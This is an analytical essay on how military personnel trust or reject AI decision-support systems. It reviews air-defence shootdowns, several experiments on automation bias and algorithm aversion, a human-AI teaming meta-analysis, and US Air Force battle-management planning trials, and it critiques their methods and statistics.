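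A system can seem accurate and still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, so a crew would rightly think such a mistake very unlikely on any given flight. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, and two of those engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly jets and killed their crews. The 18 per cent rate is the relevant one for somebody deciding whether to fire on a target that Patriot has classified as a missile.

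After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively took the units out of combat, since permission would often arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile. This looks like institutional algorithm aversion, with two visible errors outweighing nine successes. But with so many friendly flights and so few missiles, the restriction may have been reasonable. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out whether it would have let one through.

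### The Vincennes, 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, the US Navy's automated air defence system. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the ship's crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot down the airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

Aegis worked correctly, according to Kahn and colleagues. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as it might in an attack. An officer who compared that report with the altitude on the display would have had good reason to hold fire.

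The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark.

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes case as a bias against automation. This may go too far, because they say the crew "did not seem to recognize" the correct data but don't show that the crew saw it and rejected it. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after seeing it fail, whereas the Vincennes crew more probably misread a system they had no particular reason to distrust. The crew may have been more like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared, since they also reported what they expected to see.

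### Two ways to supervise similar machines

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have much the same capabilities. Either can leave the identification of aircraft to people, identify them automatically and wait for a person to approve a launch, or fire by itself unless somebody intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services nevertheless organised supervision very differently.

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
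|---|---|---|
| Preferred mode | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Human decisions, even with automatic functions available |
| Identification | Mainly by software | By several qualified sailors, who can do it manually in any mode |
| Attitude taught in training | Trust the system and fire early | Expect equipment to fail |
| Failure | Acted on a wrong classification and a false missile track | Acted on a wrong belief despite correct data |

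The Army's preference had a practical basis, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, and Hawley warns that operators who interfere too much during such an attack could be overwhelmed. The Army went wrong by using the same approach where most of the objects on the radar were friendly aircraft.

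The Navy's arrangement gives people more chances to catch a software error, but it also depends more on them reading the display correctly. A few disasters in two very different wars can't show which arrangement is safer. Some of the evidence for the Navy's attitude also dates from after the Vincennes incident. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual, which warns that identification equipment may malfunction and tells crews to get other aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. If there is no time for that, crews must assume the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew following that rule, with one minute to decide about a Tornado that didn't reply, might well have fired too.

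## What do experiments with military personnel show?

Three shootdowns can't show how often military personnel over-trust a machine or reject good advice from it. An experiment can give a better estimate, because a researcher can give hundreds of people the same advice and record what each one does with it. Few researchers have done this with military personnel. The main results of five recent experiments, four on military personnel and one on civilians, seem to conflict. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, Israeli personnel were wary of strikes that a machine proposed, and Australian trainees made much the same decisions with machine labels as without them. The results seem to conflict partly because each team measured something different.

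### Nine thousand civilians and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants learned which features of the wings and tail to look for. They then practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

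Participants then completed ten scored rounds. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from a picture that showed only part of it. After answering, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing, and they chose at random whether its recommendation was right.

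The main measure was how often people changed their answers. Among those who got AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The measure of background combined what people had heard about AI, their experience with programming and AI applications, and their answers to two quiz questions. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

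The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn counted a change of answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve doesn't show who took more bad advice. The top end is also based on very few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters scored below 0.32 on a background scale from 0 to 1.

Another of their results supports the theory better. Among participants who had done badly in practice, they compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. About half of the changes made by people with little background in AI were corrections, roughly what chance would produce. Among people with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections.

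Most participants also did little better than chance. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have got 50 per cent. People who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect practice score. It is hard to call the first group's behaviour overreliance, because people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice, even from an unfamiliar machine.

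The adviser's description also affected how often people changed their answers. They did so most often for a human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for an algorithm when it was described as still in testing, perhaps because they thought even an unfinished program would do better than a half-trained person. People with below-average trust in AI took little notice of how much testing the algorithm had undergone, so an army that publishes good test results may persuade mainly the users who already trust AI.

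### The same test at West Point

In the practice rounds of the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. This suggests that the public may not be a good stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in a war. Horowitz and Kahn had thought it could be, because they saw no reason why the two groups should differ at the task.

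The cadets took the test in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues drew the civilians from the earlier nine-country sample, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. To look for automation bias, they counted how often participants abandoned a right answer to follow a wrong AI recommendation. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

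| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times people followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share predicted by the model for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible kinds of advice came from an AI, so 236 cadets would have received AI advice in about 524 of these rounds. The table's figure of 516 is very close to this, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI was right about half the time, and dividing by half the rounds gives 7.8 per cent for cadets and 18.0 per cent for civilians. The model's predictions are nearly the same, although the model also adjusts for age, sex, practice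 scores and attitudes to AI.

The better estimate of how often an officer will be misled by a wrong recommendation is 8.3 per cent. It is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 mistakes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. The interval for civilians, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, does not overlap with it, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

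Even the 8.3 per cent figure leaves out one way in which bad advice does harm. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then made the same mistake, the researchers couldn't count the cadet as following the AI, because their answers already matched. The AI's agreement may still have removed the last chance of a second look.

#### The 45 per cent who rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion, which they defined as failing to follow correct advice, was far more common than automation bias. Aversion occurred in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. But the counts suggest that the researchers included cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and so had no reason to change their answers.

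The AI's advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers recorded aversion in 229 of those. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' initial answers must have been wrong in nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, yet they were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of the 229 cases, which would leave around 30 real rejections. That number is very rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the 258 is itself an estimate.

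The 45 per cent figure therefore can't show that cadets distrust good advice, or that they distrust it as much as civilians do. Civilians were right much less often in practice, so fewer of them would have agreed with the AI from the start, and the two groups could have behaved quite differently despite their similar totals. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. A better measure would use only the rounds in which a participant was wrong and the AI was right.

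#### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'. Part of their evidence is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent. For the civilians, the two rates were almost identical. The ratio is more reliable than the rates, because the paper's summary statistics give an overall rate of changed answers about twice as high as these figures imply.

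It is encouraging that future officers pay attention to whether a system has been tested. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to performance, because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right. Both the "extensively tested" AI and the untested one were wrong about half the time. The cadets relied on the description when deciding how much to trust the system, and they had no way to judge its record. Since the recommendations were no more reliable than a coin flip, a cadet who ignored all of them would usually have done best.

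The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the civilians.

It is less clear that the cadets' education made the difference. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the civilians on background knowledge. But in the statistical model, belonging to the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice, while neither background knowledge nor practice accuracy did. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets attended an American military academy and were 72 per cent male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43 per cent male. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also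 volunteers, 236 out of 529 invited, who earned a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training was the cause.

### Strikes proposed by a machine or by an officer

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a decision much closer to the ones that worry critics. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, they built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military has used for targeting and tested it in two experiments.

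According to Shereshevsky, participants were readier to approve a strike if an intelligence officer had supplied the information than if the AI system had. The difference was largest where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between the two groups disappeared. The abstract, reprinted in full in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the added detail as features of "explainable AI". A commenter on Schneier's post says that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data with each proposed strike.

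This is the largest of the five experiments with military participants, and it is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias and points out that legal and ethical writers often assume it without evidence. But the outcome he describes is willingness to approve a strike, and neither his account nor the abstract includes any mention of the researchers comparing the approvals with a correct answer. This limits what anyone can conclude about how good the participants' judgement was.

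Comparing how often people approve proposals from two sources shows which source they prefer, but not whether they trust both too much. Suppose that officers and a machine each propose 100 strikes, and only 40 of each are justified. If reviewers approve 70 of the officers' strikes and 60 of the machine's, a researcher will find an aversion to the machine, even though the reviewers approved at least 20 of the machine's strikes that they should have refused.

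The word "aversion" is also doubtful here. Rejecting a machine's advice is a mistake only if the machine deserves as much trust as the alternative. An officer may be sensible to ask for stronger evidence before a machine-proposed strike that could kill a family, particularly if nobody has told him how accurate the machine is. The second experiment is similarly ambiguous, because source data could close the gap in approvals either by helping a reviewer recognise a good case or by making a weak case look convincing.

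The study's conditions may explain why these findings differ from the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. This is possible, since few people want to look careless about civilian deaths in a survey. The participants also presumably had no queue of other targets and no superior waiting for the strike. Shereshevsky himself calls the research "a single study with clear limitations".

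A simpler explanation is that some commanders may not know a machine was involved. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders didn't say how the military had obtained its intelligence. The experiment compared people told that a recommendation came from a machine with people told that it came from an officer. An officer can't be more cautious about a machine's work if the report doesn't mention the machine. Any protection from aversion therefore depends on accurate labelling all the way up the chain of command.

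### A rifle or a camera

Researchers can judge whether an approval was right only if they define a correct answer, as an Australian team did in a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed with a mouse, and clicked if they decided to shoot.

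The researchers filmed actors and changed a few details at a time. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other set, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, with a box around each object and a word beside it. The labels were accurate in some of these clips and false in others. Trainees were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, so shooting was right if, for example, the person aimed a rifle at friendly troops, and wrong if the person held a camera.

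Trainees were about as likely to decide correctly with accurate labels, false labels or no labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and colleagues had expected the labels to have some effect, good or bad, and they suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves.

A more troubling finding, which the team mentions only in passing, is that trainees did much worse in the cabin clips when the person had a camera. If the team used an ordinary logistic model, as its results table suggests, the coefficients imply that trainees watching the clearer video decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle, but about 29 per cent when the person had a camera. In the poorer video, the figure for cameras was about 14 per cent, so with both videos the trainees shot most of the people who were carrying cameras.

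In the clearer video of the second set, the trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time, so accurate labels could hardly have helped. In the camera clips, the trainees judged badly by eye and an accurate label could have corrected them, but it had no measurable effect. This result is closer to harmful under-reliance than anything in the West Point figures.

There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. The first is the study's small size. 81 people each watched 12 clips, making 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. For accurate labels on the clearer camera clips, the average was 29 per cent correct, with a margin of error from about 22 to 38 per cent. The study might therefore have missed the effect of a label that saved nine out of every 100 people with cameras.

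Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that labels could be correct or incorrect, which they think may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. That would have been reasonable, because the labels were false in half of the labelled conditions, and a trainee who noticed this would have had no reason to rely on them. Real users would probably be warned too, but a system that got half of its labels wrong would soon be withdrawn from service.

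The labels also only identified objects, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The trainee could check each label against the object on the same screen, whereas an officer reviewing a score based on phone records may have to rely much more on the machine.

### Which systems senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to running a headquarters than cadets and trainees are. The survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), asked about AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad during a crisis.

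The researcher used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random. One officer might read about a precise system for non-lethal purposes with international oversight, and another about a less precise, lethal system without it. By comparing many such judgements, the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters, which is difficult to learn by asking people directly.

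The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control over it. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Oversight, especially international oversight, also increased their trust. Rank made only a limited difference, which Lushenko attributes to the strong professional culture that senior officers share.

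Lushenko says these results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers distinguish between systems, but they can't show how officers would behave when using one, because Lushenko measured the trust that officers stated in a survey. People's reliance on a system can differ from their stated opinion of it, as it did for Skitka's students, who relied heavily on an aid that they underrated.

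Lushenko also argues that the same attitudes probably apply to battlefield decisions, since senior officers connect tactics with strategy. This seems optimistic, because a captain with 30 seconds to approve a strike is unlikely to think about international oversight, even if a war college student can do so when considering a hypothetical crisis.

### Five designs compared

| Study | Sample | Task | Stakes | Time limit | Measure | Result |
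|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft, then receive advice | Hypothetical friend or enemy | 10 or 7 seconds | Changed answers, whether the advice was right or wrong | 20%, 25% and 16% at low, middle and high AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | The same | The same | The same | Right answers abandoned for wrong AI advice | 8.3% of cadets' wrong-advice rounds, 18.2% of civilians' |
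| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Assess proposed strikes | Simulated strikes, some with heavy civilian harm | Not given in the abstract | Willingness to approve | Lower for the machine, until participants got more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Simulated killing, with colleagues at risk | Clips of about 20 seconds | Correct decisions | No detectable effect of accurate or false labels |
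| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | Judge descriptions of AI systems | Hypothetical strategic decisions | Not a timed task | Stated trust | Higher with precision, human control and oversight |

The Israeli and Australian results are compatible, because a person can distrust a machine's proposal for a strike that may kill civilians and also ignore a machine's label on an object they think they can see. The West Point result fits too, because the cadets mostly kept their own answers. No experiment showed military participants following a machine's bad advice most of the time.

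All the experiments that offered advice made deference less likely than it would be at work. At West Point, the cadets gave an answer before they saw any advice. People often stick with an answer they have already given, and the screen reminded the cadets of theirs. In most targeting software, the label or proposed target appears first, and the analyst forms an opinion while looking at it. A cadet who rejects a suggestion to change "friendly" to "enemy" might still accept an "enemy" label that was there from the start.

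Bad advice was also far too common in these experiments. The AI was wrong in about half of the West Point rounds, and half of the Australian labelling conditions were false. Skitka's aid failed far less often, yet her students followed most of its wrong instructions. Her students were also steering and got the advice before they responded, so the rarity of errors can't explain the whole difference. But a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If that is right, 8.3 per cent is probably too low an estimate for cadets who use a dependable system every day.

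### A long shift, a commander and a missing label

None of the five experiments tested what happens to judgement over the hundreds of recommendations that someone in a targeting cell might review in one shift. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The critical situation, an easier round in which the AI gave wrong advice, occurred only about 258 times across 236 cadets, or about once per cadet. The Australian trainees made 12 decisions each.

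Suppose a reviewer checks 300 recommendations and 15 of them are wrong. He would miss one or two of the mistakes at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, and nearly ten at the 65 per cent rate of Skitka's students. A tired reviewer ten hours into a shift may perform more like the students, or he may become so irritated by false alarms that he rejects everything. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by running the aircraft test for eight hours.

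Pressure from superiors would be harder to simulate, and none of the accounts of these experiments describes a commander who wanted more targets or asked a participant to justify each rejection. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms for how their subordinates use AI, and that people sometimes trust a system because they see others using it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's standing instructions tell operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an operator who obeys isn't showing a psychological bias. The fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions, and an experiment on individuals won't detect it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, as well as studies of sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the armed forces.

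Trust could rise or fall over months of use. Horowitz and Kahn expect people to trust a new technology too much at first, lose trust when it disappoints them, and trust it again as it matures, perhaps excessively. A single session is too short to show these changes. In the aircraft test, participants didn't learn whether the advice had been right, so they couldn't adjust their trust to the adviser's record. To see how trust develops, researchers would have to study the same unit before it receives a system, soon after, and a year later, preferably with a log of the system's errors.

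Errors of omission are the largest gap in this research, because all the experiments on decisions tested how people respond to something a machine shows them. Kahn and colleagues say their design couldn't test omissions. When cadets received no advice, they had no chance to revise their answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the lack of advice had misled them. In the Israeli experiments, participants judged the information they received about a proposed strike, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed a school that the system had left off the map.

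Even the Australian clips without labels, which come closest, don't test omissions. A trainee who sees no labels knows that he has to search the picture himself. The danger arises when the software has drawn boxes around the cabin, the vehicle and the soldiers, because the scene then looks already checked. An experimenter could label everything in a clip except the rifle and count how many trainees see it before the person holding it takes aim.

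## Are faster decisions better decisions?

Faster decisions are better when a target is about to move or an attack is imminent, but worse when a few more minutes would have brought in information that changed the decision. Armed forces buy decision-support systems to deal with moving launchers and incoming missiles, but the same software also speeds up decisions about targets that can wait, such as buildings. An army that measures only its average decision time can't tell whether deciding faster has helped.

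### The case for speed

Taking time to decide carefully can also lead to deaths. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. If a headquarters takes half an hour to approve a strike, the bomb will hit an empty field and the launcher may fire again, perhaps at a city.

Air defence crews have even less time. If radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, flying at one kilometre a second, it arrives in a minute. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which nobody has accurate models. A ballistic missile's path depends mostly on physical laws, so software can calculate where it will land much faster than an officer can. Software is less reliable at identifying whether an object is a missile, as the loss of the British Tornado showed.

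Decision speed also matters relative to the enemy's. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole process runs at human speed, however quickly software gathers the information. An opponent willing to remove that person could decide many times faster. The article's figures come from computer security, where an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. By then, a defender who takes two days to review each repair will often be too late.

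The article limits this argument to certain decisions. It favours keeping people in charge of most planning and intelligence work, and it treats lethal decisions as a harder case than cyber defence. That caution is wise because a strike can't be undone, unlike most bad software repairs. An enemy that removes its reviewers also loses their checks for mistakes, so it may act faster but shoot down its own aircraft.

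Finally, time saved on searching can go to judgement. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who works on the US Air Force's battle management software, says in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* that he wants AI to free people for decisions "that require moral judgement". In the earlier example of a 60-minute targeting cycle, software cut 50 minutes of searching and matching to five. A commander could double the time for judgement from ten minutes to 20 and still finish in 25, more than twice as fast as before. Officials have published many figures for targets struck and minutes saved, but apparently none showing that reviewers now get longer for each target.

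### What a faster loop leaves out

James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that Boyd's loop is about much more than speed. In Boyd's full version, the most important stage is orientation, when people use experience, culture and new information to interpret what they observe. Orientation also affects what they look for, which options occur to them and how they act, and the results then change their orientation.

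Suppose a drone films 12 military trucks driving towards a bridge at night, and software correctly labels all 12 within a second. The trucks may be carrying ammunition, or they may be coming to collect the wounded under a truce that two local commanders agreed that afternoon. Faster labelling won't help an officer who hasn't heard about the truce, and it may lead her to fire before the news arrives.

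Johnson doubts that machine learning can do this kind of interpretation. It finds patterns in past data, but wars provide little suitable data, and enemies change their behaviour to break the patterns. He also worries that software can narrow people's orientation without their noticing. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people if it selects what they see without showing what it left out.

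Johnson calls the temptation to compress the cycle "rapid looping", a phrase he takes from Boyd. An army may make its small decisions faster without paying enough attention to their political effects. Boyd wrote that the faster rhythm of lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of higher ones. For example, it is useful for an artillery battery to return fire in 30 seconds, but doing so could prevent a ceasefire if its government needs six hours without firing to arrange one.

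Johnson overstates some of his argument. He says that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects", but most decisions about which gun should fire at which trench have little effect beyond that trench. Several of his examples, such as when a state should sue for peace, are questions nobody expects targeting software to answer. He treats Boyd's loop as a helpful analogy, which no experiment could easily confirm or refute. His point about orientation still seems right, because a faster answer doesn't help a commander who has misunderstood the situation.

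Branka Marijan makes a more practical objection in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* When recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement becomes a procedure, and mistakes spread faster. If one in 50 entries in a target database is out of date and nobody notices for two days, a force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit about one wrong place, while a force that strikes 300 a day will hit about 12. Marijan notes that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was probably responsible for the American strike on the girls' school in southern Iran, which killed at least 157 people. Faster decisions can still leave people less time to notice that intelligence is outdated.

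### Are people and machines better together?

Armed forces often justify keeping a person in the decision by saying that people and machines do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

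Hedges' *g* allows comparison of studies with different scoring systems by dividing the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the teams did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If only the measured score mattered, using the stronger one alone would have been better on average.

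The result depended heavily on which was stronger. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the team did better than either (0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments in the analysis illustrates this well, because the researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
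|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with an AI made four more mistakes per 100 hotel reviews than the AI alone, but 17 fewer per 100 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A reviewer checking drone video for a tank may resemble the people who identified birds. A reviewer checking a score based on phone records is probably closer to the people who judged hotel reviews, and may reject good recommendations while approving bad ones.

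The type of task mattered too. Teams lost performance when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a strike. They gained a little when creating something open-ended (0.19), which is closer to writing a plan, but that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference on average.

These findings are not a sufficient reason to remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing human-AI teams with people alone is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Average accuracy, like the totals in Skitka's experiment, gives every mistake the same weight. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular targeting cell will perform.

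Later work doesn't overturn the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23 alone, which might have meant that the loss was disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI by itself, the team did worse than the better of the two (−0.35). The margin of error for this result overlaps with that of the 2024 result (−0.23), so the difference doesn't show that teams have become worse.

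In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This fits a 2024 suggestion that machines should do only the parts at which they are clearly better, although just three of the earlier experiments had tried a planned division. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, unlike in 2024. These are correlations, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

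Another limitation of the 0.53 figure is that it combines different measures of performance, so finishing a task sooner can count as an improvement in the same way as making fewer mistakes. It shows that AI helps people, but doesn't separate better judgement from greater speed.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas that separate decision speed from decision quality, at least in part. In these trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers built planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

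| | DASH-1, spring | DASH-2, summer | DASH-3, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US and Canadian personnel | US Air Force crews | US, Canadian and British personnel |
| Task | Decide whether to strike, rescue or resupply | Match weapons to targets | Plan operations across air, sea, space and other domains |
| Time without AI | Not given | 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time with AI | One-seventh of the time without it | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
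| Quality | Machine errors "on par" with human ones | Accuracy "on par", but some plans unworkable | 48% of human plans viable, 97% of the best tool's |
| Who assessed the results | The Air Force | The Air Force | The Air Force |

The published accounts don't give the number of participants or plans scored, and they don't mention an outside assessor. The Air Force wants these tools to succeed, so an independent check would make the results more convincing.

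In DASH-1, the tools also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. But the crews first worked through a scenario without AI, then used AI on a similar one, so some of the sevenfold gain could have come from practice. Having half the crews use AI first would have shown how much.

Estimates of the speed gain in DASH-2 range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did. The wait for a set of plans fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, a factor of 120. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations came 16 times as fast. He may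 have been describing a different measurement or an average across tools.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the programme, said that not all the machine plans would work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, since people make bad plans too. The Department of War article also reports that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

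Someone still has to check a plan that software writes in eight seconds. Suppose seven plans in ten would work, and an expert needs two minutes to check each one. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to write three plans. If the expert stops at the first plan that passes, checking takes about three minutes on average, so the software still saves a lot of time. This assumes that the expert notices the problem with the cloud, but Claude described the errors as subtle.

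#### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans in the DASH-3 trial were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. Seven teams built tools for the trial, but the official account gives no scores for the other six.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains how the test favoured the software. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets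 and translated the written guidance so its software could use them.

War can put people in that position, so the result has some relevance. It suggests that well-prepared software can absorb unfamiliar material under pressure better than a tired crew can, but it doesn't show that the software would outperform experienced planners on familiar problems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

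Weather received little attention in DASH-3, although it had caused trouble in DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully model it, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. The 97 per cent score is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed mistakes like the one involving the infrared weapon.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, predicted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". To show this, the Air Force would need to publish scores for people, software and teams on the same problems. If a crew produces viable plans 48 per cent of the time and the software does so 97 per cent of the time, the crew might well make the software's plans worse, which would match the hotel review result. But an experienced crew might add as much as the people who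 identified birds did.

Ohlund described two possible roles for people in an interview with AFCEA. A person can help create the decision, or can let the computer recommend, prioritise and sequence everything and then make the final choice. He calls the second role "on the loop", although many people would call it "in the loop" because a person has to choose. The 2026 meta-analysis gives some reason to prefer giving people a defined part of the work, but the Air Force would have to compare the two arrangements to know which is better.

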